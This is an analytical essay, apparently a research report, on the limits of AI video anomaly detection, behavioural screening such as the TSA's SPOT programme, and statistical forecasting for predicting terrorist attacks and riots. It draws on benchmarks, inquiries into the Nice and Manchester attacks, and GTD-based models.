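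None of these datasets has a label for preparation for a terrorist attack, so scores on them don't measure how well software would detect it. The closest labels, shootings and explosions, apply only once an attack has begun. *A Survey on Video Anomaly Detection via Deep Learning* (Alinezhad Noghre, Danesh Pazho and Tabkhi, 2025) mentions loitering in a restricted area as an anomaly that builds up slowly. Even a detector that recognised loitering perfectly would not show why the person was there.

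### The 2026 audit

Most benchmarks take their training and test footage from the same cameras, but when a city adds a camera, it has no training footage from that camera at first. In *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (June 2026), Rashidi measured how much performance remains when the scene changes.

The audit used four datasets (UCSD Ped1, UCSD Ped2, Avenue and ShanghaiTech Campus) and four general-purpose image encoders. For each combination, the software stored the encoder's lists of numbers for normal training frames from one dataset. It then compared every test frame with the five most similar stored frames:

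score = 1 − average similarity to the five nearest normal frames

Testing every encoder on every pair of datasets gave 64 results, 48 of them with a change of dataset. The average AUCs were:

| Encoder | Same dataset | Another dataset |
|---|---:|---:|
| CLIP | 0.706 | 0.495 |
| DINOv2 | 0.725 | 0.490 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.686 | 0.511 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.698 | 0.501 |
| Average | 0.704 | 0.499 |

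On a new dataset, the detectors did no better than chance. The worst result was 0.340, meaning that normal frames usually received higher abnormality scores than abnormal ones. The stored frames reflected how the first place looked, so the detectors scored ordinary views of the second place as abnormal. Rashidi tried a different scoring rule on three of the datasets and found almost the same drop, from 0.704 to 0.497.

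Some transfers succeeded despite the low average. With DINOv2, a detector built on ShanghaiTech's varied scenes scored 0.714 on UCSD Ped2, while one built on UCSD Ped2 scored 0.350 on ShanghaiTech. Rashidi also concludes that the strongest encoder transfers worst. That seems overstated, because all four encoders are on average within about 0.01 of chance on new datasets, and DINOv2 falls furthest mainly because it starts highest.

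With the threshold low enough to catch 90% of abnormal frames, the median across all 64 tests was about 31,931 false alarms an hour. The audit assumes ten frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, so the detector was flagging roughly 89% of normal frames. Flagging 90% of frames at random, or 32,400 an hour, would achieve the same recall, so the detector's scores carried almost no information. In tests without a change of dataset, the median was still 26,406 false alarms an hour, or 73% of frames.

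No operator would receive nine separate alerts a second, because a real system merges consecutive flagged frames into one event. It also doesn't need to flag 90% of a fight's frames to report the fight, so it could use a higher threshold. The detectors were also deliberately simple. They weren't trained for the task, and they judged single still images, in which running is hard to recognise. Rashidi acknowledges that trained detectors, or ones that use motion, might do better.

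Merging frames into events helps, but not always enough. In *From Frames to Events*, Rashvand, Yao and colleagues (2026) turned the output of three pose detectors into events and counted an alert as correct if it overlapped sufficiently with a labelled event. At the loosest overlap threshold, 58% to 65% of alerts were correct on ShanghaiTech Campus, but just under 10% were correct on NWPU Campus, which has footage from 43 cameras. One detector found 62% of the 137 events in NWPU Campus, which implies about 850 alerts if just under 10% were correct. If the cameras recorded 25 frames a second, the footage lasts a little over four hours, so an operator would have received about 200 alerts an hour. Some of the incorrect alerts were probably fragments of real events, and an operator might not have minded those.

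### Detectors that transfer better

Pose methods lose less performance than the audit's detectors when the scene changes, since a skeleton looks much the same against any background. When Rashvand and colleagues trained their movement vocabulary on a separate collection of recorded human motion, its AUC on ShanghaiTech Campus was 0.751, compared with 0.806 after training on the site's own footage. On NWPU Campus the AUC was 0.615 without local training and 0.617 with it, though performance that weak had little room to fall. On HuVAD it was 0.574 without local training and 0.653 with it.

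The best evidence of transfer comes from a method that compares video with sentences. Nguetche and colleagues didn't train on any of their three test sets, and they chose the settings for each set using labels from the other two. The method still reached AUCs of 0.903 on UCF-Crime, 0.959 on XD-Violence and 0.953 on MSAD, a third surveillance set. The best trained detector in their comparison reached 0.887 on MSAD. The audit's chance-level result therefore doesn't apply to every current method.

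There are two reasons not to expect the same scores in a control room. First, the method estimates what is normal from the whole recording, including footage after the moment being scored, so it couldn't run live without changes. Yin and colleagues use only the opening frames of each video, which is closer to live use. Second, the scores are AUCs pooled across videos. Nguetche and colleagues found that the older detector they built on had an AUC of 0.83 to 0.92 between videos but only 0.58 to 0.72 within them.

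Another option is to adapt the detector to each camera after installing it. *ALFred* (Yao, Alinezhad Noghre et al., 2025) simulated this with HuVAD footage. People reviewed the detector's alerts, the false ones went back into training as examples of normal behaviour, and the software kept recalculating the alert threshold. Three pose detectors still wrongly flagged between 31% and 40% of normal cases and missed between 25% and 41% of abnormal ones. A city with hundreds of cameras would also have to pay people to review the alerts from each one.

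### Unusual and dangerous

Even a detector that transferred perfectly to every camera and flagged every rare event would not be a detector of danger. As Rashidi puts it, "Rarity is not threat." A bicycle on a footpath is rare in the UCSD footage but threatens hardly anyone, while a dangerous act that looks ordinary gets a low anomaly score.

Bayes' rule makes the difference precise. If x is what the camera shows, then

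P(attack | x) = P(x | attack) × P(attack) / P(x)

A detector trained on normal footage estimates only whether a scene x is rare, meaning that its probability P(x) is small. Seeing x raises the probability of an attack only if x is more common before or during attacks than at other times. A commuter in a chicken costume is very rare, but there is no reason to think attackers wear chicken costumes more often than other people do. If they don't, P(x | attack) equals P(x), and by Bayes' theorem seeing the costume leaves the probability of an attack unchanged.

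Normal behaviour also depends on the place. Punching that suggests violence in a station is ordinary exercise in a boxing gym. One of the HuVAD cameras films an area where security staff practise fighting, so simulated fights count as normal there. Yao and colleagues tested three pose detectors on that camera, and all scored between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than chance, even after training on its footage. Operators could at least give a vision-language model a written note that staff practise fighting there.

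Weakly supervised and vision-language detectors come closer to measuring danger because their labels and descriptions name harmful events such as shootings. However, they estimate how closely a scene resembles violence that is already visible. To warn of an attack beforehand, a detector would have to distinguish footage of an attacker preparing from footage in general, and the test sets contain nothing from which it could learn to do so.

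## What can be seen before an attack

Cameras recorded the attackers visiting the sites before the attacks in Nice in 2016 and Manchester in 2017, but nobody recognised the purpose of the visits. Software might learn to recognise such visits if an attentive person could have done so, but not if they looked like ordinary behaviour.

### Nice and Manchester

On 14 July 2016, a man drove a truck into the crowd celebrating the French national holiday on the seafront in Nice and killed 86 people. A few days later the Paris prosecutor, François Molins, said that cameras had filmed the attacker driving the truck along the same seafront on 12 and 13 July.

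These visits are the best evidence for Houlié's claim that algorithms would have recognised abnormal behaviour in Nice. Software that tracked vehicles across days could have flagged the truck's repeated returns. But delivery trucks often return to the same streets, so the police would have needed a further reason to stop this one.

On 22 May 2017, Salman Abedi detonated a bomb in the foyer of the Manchester Arena as a concert ended, killing 22 people. The public inquiry chaired by Sir John Saunders, which reported on the arena's security in 2021, found that Abedi had visited the site on 18 and 21 May and again earlier on the day of the attack. That night, a man waiting to collect a teenager saw Abedi with a large rucksack, asked him about it and got no real answer. The man told a steward about a quarter of an hour before the explosion. The steward eventually told a colleague, but the concern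 never reached the security control room.

The inquiry concluded that security staff should have identified Abedi as a threat and intervened. It found that he would probably have detonated the bomb anyway, but very likely with fewer deaths and injuries. The man who raised the concern could walk over to Abedi and ask him a question, which a camera can't do. Better detection would have achieved little unless the stewards had passed the warning on.

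Lowrance and Pfaff report in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Disrupt Terrorist Operations* that neighbours had earlier told the police that Abedi had made statements supporting terrorism. They also note that a computer system selected ten of the 19 hijackers of 11 September 2001 for additional screening, but the only consequence was that airlines didn't load those ten men's luggage until the men had boarded. Lowrance and Pfaff argue that AI could do better by combining weak signs from different stages of a plot. This is plausible, but the value of a combination depends on how many harmless people also show it.

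### Signs that harmless people share

People who know the outcome of an event tend to think it was easier to foresee than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975 by giving people accounts of unfamiliar historical events. Those who had learned the outcome judged it more likely than those who hadn't.

An inquiry into an attack is especially prone to this bias because it starts with the attacker and works backwards. It can establish that he visited the site three times, but inquiries seldom count the harmless people who did the same. Without that count, nobody can tell whether repeated visits are much rarer among harmless people than among attackers, which they must be to be useful as a warning sign.

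In an invented example, 80% of attackers linger in a station before an attack, and only 2% of ordinary passengers do. These figures favour lingering as a warning sign, since they make it 40 times more common among attackers. In a station with 100,000 passengers a day, 2,000 harmless people would still linger every day. After an attack, investigators would find the one attacker on film and have no reason to look for the others.

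Published lists of warning signs have the same weakness. Lowrance and Pfaff cite eight signs that experts have identified, including surveillance, inquiries, acquiring supplies and "suspicious behavior". Tourists also film stations and ask staff questions, and "suspicious behavior" assumes that the observer already knows what is suspicious. *Video surveillance and counterterrorism*, a study funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, uses case studies of attempted attacks to look for links between suspicious behaviour and possible threats. Such cases can suggest which behaviours to look for, but finding out how common those behaviours are requires footage of ordinary days.

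Context sometimes explains a person's anxiety. Venema, in *All Eyes And Ears*, imagines an anxious man at an airport holding a dozen red roses. An officer would guess that he was waiting for someone he loved, while a machine might flag only the anxiety. Current models that analyse a whole scene may well detect the roses. But many anxious travellers carry nothing that explains their mood, which leaves both officers and machines with little evidence of its cause.

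### SPOT at American airports

In 2007, the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began rolling out Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), a programme to pick out dangerous people by their behaviour. By 2012, about 3,000 officers were watching passengers at 176 airports. *Aviation Security* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, put the programme's cost by then at about $900 million.

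The officers worked rather like an anomaly detector. In pairs, they watched the queue, chatted briefly with passengers and gave them points for signs of stress, fear or deception that were unusual for that place. Their training covered 94 such signs and related indicators. TSA analysts assumed that one officer could assess 450 passengers an hour, or one every eight seconds. Anyone who scored above a threshold faced a search and a casual conversation, which took 13 minutes on average. The officers called the police over a higher score or a discovery such as a forged document.

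GAO examined two years of records from 49 airports. Officers had referred about 61,000 passengers for this extra screening, and the police had arrested 365 of them, or 0.6%. At 13 minutes per referral, officers spent about 36 hours on screening for every arrest. The recorded reasons for arrest included outstanding warrants, suspected drugs, undeclared currency and "other", but there was no category for terrorism. Officials said that air marshals had forwarded 50 to 60 referrals to other agencies to look for terrorist links, but the TSA rarely if ever learned what those agencies found.

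The best evidence for SPOT came from a study the Department of Homeland Security published in 2011. At 43 airports, it compared 23,265 passengers whom officers had selected by SPOT's rules with 71,589 selected at random. SPOT was between 4 and 52 times more likely than random selection to identify a "high-risk" passenger, depending on how the study defined the term. The comparison was not fair, however, so even the lower figure is weaker evidence than it appears.

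GAO found several reasons to doubt the comparison between passengers selected by SPOT's rules and those selected at random. Officers knew which passengers were the random ones and may have searched them less thoroughly. Passengers selected by SPOT's rules already had points, so they needed fewer additional points before officers called the police, and only the police could make an arrest. Some officers also used their own methods instead of random selection, such as calling out a number that came to mind. The department disputed GAO's analysis and called its conclusions misleading.

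"High-risk" meant carrying forged documents or a seriously prohibited item, or being arrested. A sign that helps find people with forged passports may not help find attackers. GAO cites a 2008 review in which JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, criticised earlier studies for treating the two as equivalent. JASON also objected that researchers had decided only afterwards that guilt explained the abnormal behaviour.

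The wider research was discouraging too. GAO reviewed four meta-analyses, which together pooled the results of more than 400 studies of lie detection. Participants distinguished lies from truth 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. People trained in fields such as law enforcement did no better than untrained people in the one meta-analysis that compared them. Little research had examined whether behaviour reveals an intention to do harm, which was the question that mattered to the TSA.

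The officers also applied the signs inconsistently. Their referrals ranged from 0 to 26 per 160 hours of work. The airport where they worked explained more of this variation than any other factor GAO examined, which could partly reflect differences in passengers. But 21 of the 25 officers GAO interviewed said that officers could interpret certain behaviours differently. At an airport in another country, researchers found that passengers selected for their behaviour were more likely to need further questioning than passengers selected at random, but no more likely than passengers of similar physical appearance. They concluded that the higher rate was "more the result of profiling" than of observing behaviour.

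The TSA then cut the programme's funding and shortened its list to 36 indicators, for which it cited 178 sources. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that 137 of these were news articles, opinion pieces, presentations and screenshots of medical websites. Only three of the 178 sources provided valid evidence for the indicators they were cited for. Those three supported eight indicators, and the other 28 had no valid evidence. GAO later reported that the TSA still had no data on the programme's effectiveness.

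Attackers may still behave differently from everyone else. GAO judged the 2011 data too unreliable to show whether the signs worked. It also described more promising results from interviewing, where an unexpected question can help expose a liar, but software that only watches through a camera can't ask questions.

### Predicting crime from camera footage

Experiments with street cameras suggest that people can see more in advance. Troscianko, Holmes and colleagues (2004), in *What happens next?*, showed 100 scenes from British towns to 50 professional observers and 50 untrained ones. Eighteen scenes stopped just before a fight or vandalism, 18 showed similar situations in which nothing happened, and 64 were neutral. Both groups could tell the scenes that led to crime from the others, mainly by gestures and body position.

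In Crundall and Eyre-Jackson's *Predicting criminal incidents on the basis of non-verbal behaviour*, the professionals did no better than the untrained observers, correctly classifying 69.5% of the crime scenes and their matches, compared with 72% for the untrained group. Grant and Williams's *The importance of perceiving social contexts when predicting crime and antisocial behaviour* describes a smaller experiment, in which 12 camera operators and 12 inexperienced people watched 24 scenes, half of which led to an antisocial act. The operators were right 55.5% of the time and the inexperienced people 46.5%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

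Crundall and Eyre-Jackson suspected that the first experiment had hidden the benefit of experience. Its clips froze on the last frame for five seconds, which gave untrained people time to find a clue that an expert would have spotted at once. They tested 30 police officers and 30 members of the public on 20 clips from Nottingham, half of which ended just before an assault, theft or other crime. The screen went black at the end for half of the participants, while the last frame stayed visible for the rest.

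Overall, participants correctly identified 73% of the crime clips and 65% of the harmless ones. The police identified more of the crime clips than the public did and were better at choosing which of four crimes was about to happen (55.7% against 49.6%, where guessing would give 25%). The police also seemed better at telling the two kinds of clip apart when the screen went black, but this result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.078).

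The clearest difference between the groups was that the police predicted a crime more readily, whether or not one followed. This lower threshold, as it would be called in software, partly explains why they caught more of the crimes. It may be sensible for an officer who would rather check ten harmless arguments than miss a stabbing. Half of the clips led to a crime, a far higher share than in the footage an operator sees on an ordinary shift.

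Marchment and Gill's review of such research, *How robust is the evidence base for the human ability to recognise*, is bleaker. It puts accuracy at around chance and finds no significant difference between experts and novices. "Around chance" seems too low for street violence, given the results of Troscianko and colleagues. The review also finds that training in reading behaviour and familiarity with the area may help, so an officer who knows a square well could be a better observer than these experiments suggest.

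They also test only part of an operator's job. *Looking for trouble* points out that an operator must first choose the right scene from many screens. Experience may matter more in making that choice, since operators learn which places get busy or violent at which hours. Software could help even if it only ranked the screens for a person to look at.

However, these results transfer poorly to terrorism. The crime clips ended moments before the act, and some already showed two people squaring up to each other. An attacker who has no quarrel with anyone present may show no such signs. Hostile reconnaissance happens days before an attack, when the person may show no anger or haste.

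### What ADABTS built

The European Union project ADABTS (Automatic Detection of Abnormal Behaviour and Threats in crowded Spaces) tried to automate crowd surveillance. According to *Increasing public safety*, published by CORDIS, the EU's research information service, the team first modelled threats and abnormal behaviour in an airport, a stadium and a town centre. It then developed software to detect them with cameras and microphones.

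The video software tracked several people at once and analysed the flow of a crowd. The audio software recognised unusual sounds and sorted them into types, including gunshots, breaking glass, screams and offensive songs. The system could then follow the people near a sound over a longer period. This is a sensible way to find a disturbance quickly, but gunshots and screams usually mean the violence has already started.

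CORDIS reports that the researchers tested these components, but gives no recall or false-alarm rate and doesn't say whether the scenes were real or acted. The system was expected to reject "the majority of recorded footage" and keep the suspicious events. That is a modest target for a large network, because even if a system rejected 99% of the footage from 300 cameras running all day, people would still have to check 72 hours of video every day. ADABTS therefore provides very little evidence that software can recognise an attack before it begins.

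### Too few attacks to learn from

A shortage of real examples would hold back any project to detect preparations for an attack on video. A system that detects fights can be trained on hundreds of recorded fights, but few attackers have been filmed while preparing, and the police may keep that footage as evidence. Investigators can usually label it only after an attack, once they know whom to look for. If the police arrest an attacker early, he may never reach the place where a camera would have filmed him.

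Developers can hire actors instead. An actor asked to look suspicious will perform the director's idea of suspicion, perhaps by glancing around or pacing. Software trained on this footage learns to detect that performance, and may score very well on other scenes staged with the same instructions. Video from a generative model has a similar drawback, because somebody has to describe the behaviour it should show.

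Vision-language models can work from a description instead of examples, but someone has to be able to write that description. A fight is easy to describe, but to detect reconnaissance, the operator would need a description that fits attackers and few other people. The TSA spent years looking for such a description, and it could observe its passengers much more closely than most street cameras can.

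Even a good detector would be hard to verify. Suppose researchers obtained ten recordings of real preparation and the software flagged all ten. A detector with a true recall of only 74% would flag all ten about one time in 20 (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the result wouldn't rule out missing a quarter of attackers. The recordings might also come from different countries and kinds of attack, and future attackers may adapt to the surveillance.

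### How foiled plots came to light

When the police stop an attack, it is usually because someone has tipped them off or because they were already investigating the people involved. Kevin Strom and colleagues, in *Building on Clues* (2010), studied 86 foiled and executed plots against American targets between 1999 and 2009. Observations by the police or the public led to the discovery of more than 80% of the foiled plots. RAND's *Mass Attacks Defense Toolkit* (2022), which also covers attacks without a terrorist motive, likewise stresses the importance of tips from the public.

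Some of the tips that Strom and colleagues counted concerned visible behaviour, including surveillance of a target, so preparation can sometimes look odd enough for a passer-by to report it. But the tips also included direct reports of a plot and the discovery of suspicious documents, which a camera over a public square could not have supplied.

Counts of foiled plots overrepresent plotters who confide in friends or recruit helpers, because doing so gives other people a chance to report them. Plotters who tell nobody are more likely to appear among the completed attacks. It is also uncertain how many of the foiled plotters would have carried out an attack. The figures show where warnings have come from, but they can't show how many more a good camera system might have added.

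A recent arrest in Germany fits the pattern. On 30 November 2026, police in Trier detained a 22-year-old Jordanian exchange student after his social media posts led them to consider him a serious threat, according to The Straits Times' *German police detain Jordanian student over threat to Trier Christmas market* (2026). They closed the city's Christmas market for several hours to keep a crowd from gathering there and becoming a target.

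The warning seems to have come from people who saw a video the suspect had put online. Tahir (2026), in *Students raised alarm over Jordanian who 'posted German Christmas market suicide attack video'*, credits students, while Ammon News' *German media reveal details of Jordanian student's arrest in Trier* cites German reports that a university in Amman alerted the Trier police. Both could be true if the students told the university. The police cited concrete information from several sources. Tageblatt's *Nach Großlage in Trier* (2026) reported that the suspect's plans and motive were still unclear the day after the arrest. It is therefore too early to say whether the police prevented an attack.

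Lowrance and Pfaff recommend using AI to scan social media for threats like this one. Scanning posts is a different task from analysing how a crowd moves. A video announcing an attack is also a far more specific warning than a man walking past a market twice. This video gave the police a suspect's name and a reason to close the market before they had found him.

However, information about a person doesn't always lead to an arrest in time. Less than four months earlier, a 21-year-old man had driven a minivan into Pride celebrations in Berlin and killed one person. The police said he already had a record of Islamist extremist activity.

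## Forecasting the place and time of attacks

The warning in Trier concerned one man, whereas forecasting models estimate how likely an attack is in a given area and period, mainly from the record of earlier attacks. To be useful, a forecast must be narrow enough to act on and more accurate than an obvious guess, such as that attacks will occur wherever they occurred last month.

### The record of past attacks

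Many of these models are trained on the Global Terrorism Database (GTD), a catalogue of attacks worldwide compiled by researchers at the University of Maryland. Each record gives the date and place of an attack, the type of attack, weapon and target, the numbers killed and injured, and the group responsible, if known. Ding and colleagues (2017) report in *Understanding the dynamics of terrorism events with multiple-discipline datasets* that the database lists more than 14,800 events and 38,430 deaths for 2015.

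An incident is recorded only if it was intentional, involved violence or an immediate threat of violence, and was not carried out by a state. Researchers then filter the records further. *Predicting non-state terrorism worldwide* (Python, Bender and colleagues, 2021) kept incidents outside legitimate warfare that had a political, economic, religious or social goal, or that aimed to send a message to people beyond the victims. Another team could reasonably use different criteria and would then be forecasting something slightly different.

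The records are also incomplete. Deadly attacks are more likely to reach the database than harmless ones, and reporting is worse under autocratic governments. A model therefore learns partly where attacks happen and partly where people report them. Testing it on later records won't reveal the problem, because those records have the same gaps.

### How one attack raises the estimated risk of another

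Attacks often come in runs, because a group has begun a campaign, a rival has retaliated or somebody has imitated what they saw on the news. A self-exciting model, or Hawkes process, represents this by letting each attack raise the estimated rate of further attacks for a while. Seismologists use the same idea for aftershocks. The rate at time t, called the intensity, is

λ(t) = μ + sum over all earlier attacks i of α · exp(−β(t − tᵢ))

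where μ is the background rate, tᵢ is the time of an earlier attack, α is the jump in the rate after each attack, and β sets how quickly that jump fades.

In an invented example, a region has a background rate of 0.02 attacks a day (one every 50 days), with α = 0.05 and β = 0.1. Immediately after an attack, the rate rises to 0.07. A week later, the extra 0.05 has shrunk to 0.05 × e^(−0.7), or about 0.025, so the rate is 0.045. Without another attack, the rate is almost back to 0.02 after a month. A second attack on day seven would raise it to about 0.095.

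The probability of at least one attack in a week is 1 − exp(−total), where the total is the attack rate summed over the seven days. In a quiet week the total is 0.14 and the probability is 13%. In the week after an attack the total is 0.39 and the probability is 32%, which might well justify extra patrols. But in a city with one attack every 20 years, the probability in a quiet week is about 0.1%. If an attack raised it by the same proportion, it would still be below 0.3%.

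A model can fit the data well even if one attack didn't cause the next. Two bombings by the same cell look the same in the data as a bombing and an imitation. The difference matters once the police arrest the cell, because the model would keep forecasting follow-up attacks even though the cell could no longer carry them out.

Wang, Wang and Li (2023), in *Modeling Terror Attacks with Self-Exciting Point Processes*, fitted self-exciting models to attacks in the United States, Turkey and the Philippines. Many attacks share a date, so they extended the models to let one attack influence another on the same day. They also combined simulation with a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the number of attacks. A national count might help a government set a budget, but it doesn't predict where any of the attacks will happen.

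A study of individual cities casts some doubt on how much the self-exciting term adds. Guo (2019), in *Common statistical patterns in urban terrorism*, examined more than 30,000 attacks in over 7,000 cities and found that the gaps between attacks in a city follow an exponential distribution. If the pattern held exactly, an attack would be no more likely the day after the last one than a year after it, and α would be zero.

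The assumption that each city has a constant rate of attacks doesn't hold exactly. Guo's formulas explain at most 87% of the variation in frequency, so clustering could explain some of the rest. The formulas also describe how past attacks were distributed, which is easier than predicting new ones. Still, a constant rate is a simple baseline that a Hawkes model should have to beat on attacks that happened after its training data ended.

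### A worldwide forecast by cell and week

Python and colleagues ran a much larger test of that kind. They divided the inhabited areas of countries with recorded attacks into cells of half a degree of latitude and longitude, about 55 kilometres on each side at the equator. The 26,551 cells and 795 weeks from 2002 to 2016 gave about 21 million combinations of cell and week, of which about 99.8% contained no attacks. The models had to predict whether each combination contained at least one.

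The models used 34 inputs. Twenty described the country's political system and features of the place, such as population density, roads, terrain, brightness at night and distance from a border. The other 14 described recent attacks in the cell, nearby or in the same country. Python and colleagues built separate models for 13 regions of the world. The most consistently accurate method was gradient boosting, which adds small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

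The team trained each model on several years of data and then made weekly predictions for the following year, with 2012 to 2016 as the test years. The baselines were autoregressive models, which predict attacks only from recent attacks. The full models, which also used information about the place, did better in most regions, most clearly where attacks were frequent.

The best models' AUCs ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 across the regions. Because a high AUC can hide low precision when events are rare, Python and colleagues also reported average precision. It was between 17% and 51% in the Middle East and North Africa, South Asia and Southeast Asia, where attacks were most frequent. In North America, Central America and the Caribbean, Central Asia, East Asia, and Australasia and Oceania, it was between 0.2% and 2%. (Europe was in neither group.)

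In Central Asia, the best model was much better than guessing but still of little practical use. Only 0.022% of the region's cell-weeks contained an attack, or about one in 4,500. The model's average precision was 63 times what random guessing would give, or about 1.4%. At that precision, the police would receive about 70 wrong warnings for each correct one, each covering a whole cell for a week. In all the regions where attacks were very rare, the models also did poorly on a measure of whether their probabilities were reliable and definite.

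Even the better scores may come more from predicting where attacks happen than when. Apart from the time since the last attack, the most important inputs were population density, night-time brightness, roads, local economic output and travel time to a large city, none of which changes from week to week. A model that never updated its ranking of the cells could still have a high AUC, as did classifiers in Song and Lee's experiment that gave every frame of a video the same score. Comparing each model with the long-run attack rate of every cell would have shown how well it predicted timing.

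The results for the most important input, the time since the last attack, are puzzling. Python and colleagues write that the predicted risk rises with this time, levelling off after about 200 weeks in Southeast Asia, and that this shows terrorists returning to the same places. A Hawkes model assumes the reverse, that risk is highest just after an attack. The charts from Python and colleagues show associations inside a complicated model, so they are weak evidence either way, and it would be unwise to base patrol schedules on them.

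Live forecasts would also be harder than these tests. Several inputs count the previous week's attacks, so somebody would have to find, check and classify them within days. Python and colleagues also point out that attackers may move elsewhere when the police reinforce an area. They think predictions could still help by forcing attackers away from the places that suit them best.

### News reports and language models

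Where attacks are rare, researchers have looked for other signals. *Predicting terrorist attacks in the United States using localized news data* uses local news coverage to predict whether an attack will happen in a given state on a given date. It contrasts the United States with Iraq, which had 2,466 attacks in 2017, 1,154 of them by Islamic State. The best model, a random forest, had an AUC of at least 0.667, according to the GDELT Project, whose news database the researchers used. The model therefore ranked a day with an attack above a day without one about two times in three. That is better than chance, but a state police force could hardly plan around the predictions, because nearly all the flagged days would pass without an attack.

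Language models can turn news reports and posts into inputs for a forecast, but so far some of this work predicts something other than the place and time of an attack. *Terrorism group prediction using feature combination and BiGRU with self-attention mechanism* (Abdalsalam, Li and colleagues, 2024) used the GTD and a small language model, DistilBERT, to predict which group was behind an attack. This could help investigators, but only after the attack.

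Forecasts made by a large language model are hard to test, because a model trained on reports of the 2024 attacks may appear to predict them when it is only reproducing those reports. A fair test has to use attacks that happened after the model's training text ended, and any search tools must return nothing written after the forecast date. The test also needs enough attacks to measure recall, and in a city with few attacks these could take many years to accumulate.

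Lowrance and Pfaff are more optimistic. They suggest that AI could predict attacks from patterns in the weather, symbolic events, activity around religious and cultural centres, and the locations of earlier attacks. Their most concrete example is Fraym, a data company that used vaccination rates in Burkina Faso as a sign of how well the state functioned. They say Fraym forecast very accurately where terrorists would take control, but the source they cite is the company's own blog. Control of territory also changes much more slowly than the risk of an attack on a particular day, so accurate forecasts of control would be weak evidence that AI can predict attacks.

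### The probability of very large attacks

Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, analysed 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. They estimated an 11% to 35% probability of at least one attack as deadly as 11 September 2001 anywhere in the world during those 40 years. At a constant rate, this equals 0.3% to 1.1% a year. They concluded that the 2001 attack was not a statistical outlier.

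The estimate depends on the shape of the distribution. In a heavy-tailed distribution, very large events are rare but far more common than they would be under a bell curve. A power law is the usual example:

P(at least x deaths) = (x / x₀)^(−k), for x of at least x₀

Suppose that k = 1.4 and that the law applies to attacks with at least ten deaths (x₀ = 10). These numbers are invented. An attack with ten times as many deaths is then about 25 times rarer, and about one attack in 2,900 kills 3,000 people or more. Among 1,000 independent attacks, the probability of at least one that large is

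1 − (1 − 1/2,900)^1,000 ≈ 29%

If the death tolls had the same average, 35, but followed an exponential distribution above ten, the probability of an attack as deadly as September 11 would be effectively zero, and an analyst who assumed such a thin tail could call it impossible.

The heavy tail also makes the probability very sensitive to k. It rises to 66% with k = 1.2 and falls to 10% with k = 1.6. Most of the evidence about k comes from moderate attacks. Only about four of the 1,000 attacks would kill 500 people or more, so there is very little evidence on whether the same formula holds for the deadliest attacks. I think Clauset and Woodard's wide range is a strength, because a single figure would have hidden this uncertainty.

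The journal published the study with responses from other statisticians. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, notes that some disputed the assumptions that attacks are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. Attacks aren't independent if one can trigger another. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) argues that the timescales involved aren't useful for policy and that long historical trends are a poor basis for predicting rare events.

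Clauset and Woodard also estimated the probability of a catastrophic attack in the following decade under three scenarios, and found that it was not significantly different from the historical probability. Later events can hardly test this, because a decade gives only one result, and if the probability was, say, 30%, neither an attack nor the absence of one would be surprising. Such an estimate may help a government or an insurer decide how much to prepare for a catastrophe, but it does not help a police commander decide which city to protect.

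### Forecasting riots in France

*Contre les violences urbaines, la police française expérimente une IA* (Blanvillain, 21 October 2026) reported that French police were experimenting with AI to "prevent riots" by predicting crowd movements, following the example of several other countries. This could mean forecasting a riot days ahead or following a crowd already in the street. The article is evidence that the experiment is under way, but it does not yet show how accurate the predictions are.

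Riots should be easier to forecast than terrorist attacks. They are more frequent, which gives a model more examples. Many grow out of demonstrations, whose organisers have to announce the time and place to draw a crowd, while attackers keep their plans secret because disclosure would probably lead to arrest. Tension can also build over several days of smaller clashes, and violence on one night is a reasonable predictor of violence on the next.

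Even so, French intelligence had just misjudged an advertised protest that was followed by looting and destruction. Calls to demonstrate on 17 October had circulated for more than a month, and school and university students had been protesting for three weeks, according to Carbonnet (2026). On 16 October, the interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, said he expected 250 actions and 80 street gatherings and feared damage by the far left, LCP's *Manifestation du 17 octobre* (2026) reported.

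The domestic intelligence service responsible had predicted a far smaller turnout at the 17 October protests, according to Intelligence Online's *Après le 17 octobre, la Direction nationale du renseignement territorial* (2026). Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu admitted to members of parliament that the services had failed to anticipate their scale, Public Sénat's *Violences du 17 octobre* (2026) reported. RTL's *Ce n'est que le premier jour de la révolution* (2026) links the failure to the difficulty of telling real calls to protest from false leads on social media.

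The date was public, so the hard part was predicting how many people would come and how many would turn violent. The same service and its Paris counterpart use a French company's software to watch social networks, especially TikTok, according to Intelligence Online's *Sahar, les grandes oreilles du renseignement intérieur pour surveiller TikTok* (2026). More monitoring may not improve such predictions, because a post calling for revolution is easy to write and thousands of people may share it without leaving home.

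The French government planned to deploy 70,000 security personnel across the country for another day of expected protests on 31 October, according to Euronews' *France to deploy 70,000 officers as it preps for Halloween protests* (2026). Deploying that many people is one way to cope with a forecast that gives the date but not the places where they will be needed. A useful riot model would let the government send fewer people to better-chosen places. To show that a model could do this, its developers would have to compare its forecasts for later protests with those of a simple rule, such as expecting trouble wherever somebody has called a protest or there was violence the week before.

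La Quadrature du Net (2024) examined predictive policing software used by the French gendarmerie and municipal police forces, and warned that such systems can reinforce themselves. If police send more officers to a district because of a forecast, they record more offences there, and the new records raise the next forecast. This matters less for bombings, which people report whether or not a patrol is nearby. It could matter a good deal for riots, since officers decide which disturbances to record and their arrival may raise tension.

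### From a region to a square

A half-degree cell at the latitude of Paris covers about 2,000 square kilometres, roughly 20 times the area of the city. Suppose a reliable model gave such a cell a 10% chance of an attack in the coming week, an extraordinarily high figure for western Europe. If the cell contained 200 crowded public places, each busy 12 hours a day, there would be 16,800 combinations of place and hour, and the average probability of an attack in each would be about one in 168,000. Even for a public square 50 times as likely as average to be the target, the probability would be about one in 3,400 in any given hour.

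Using smaller cells and shorter periods doesn't solve this, because the number of attacks stays the same while the number of cases without one grows. Cutting each cell into 100 squares and each week into 168 hours would turn 21 million cases into more than 350 billion. A model could still produce a figure for every square and hour, but most of the detail would come from its assumptions.

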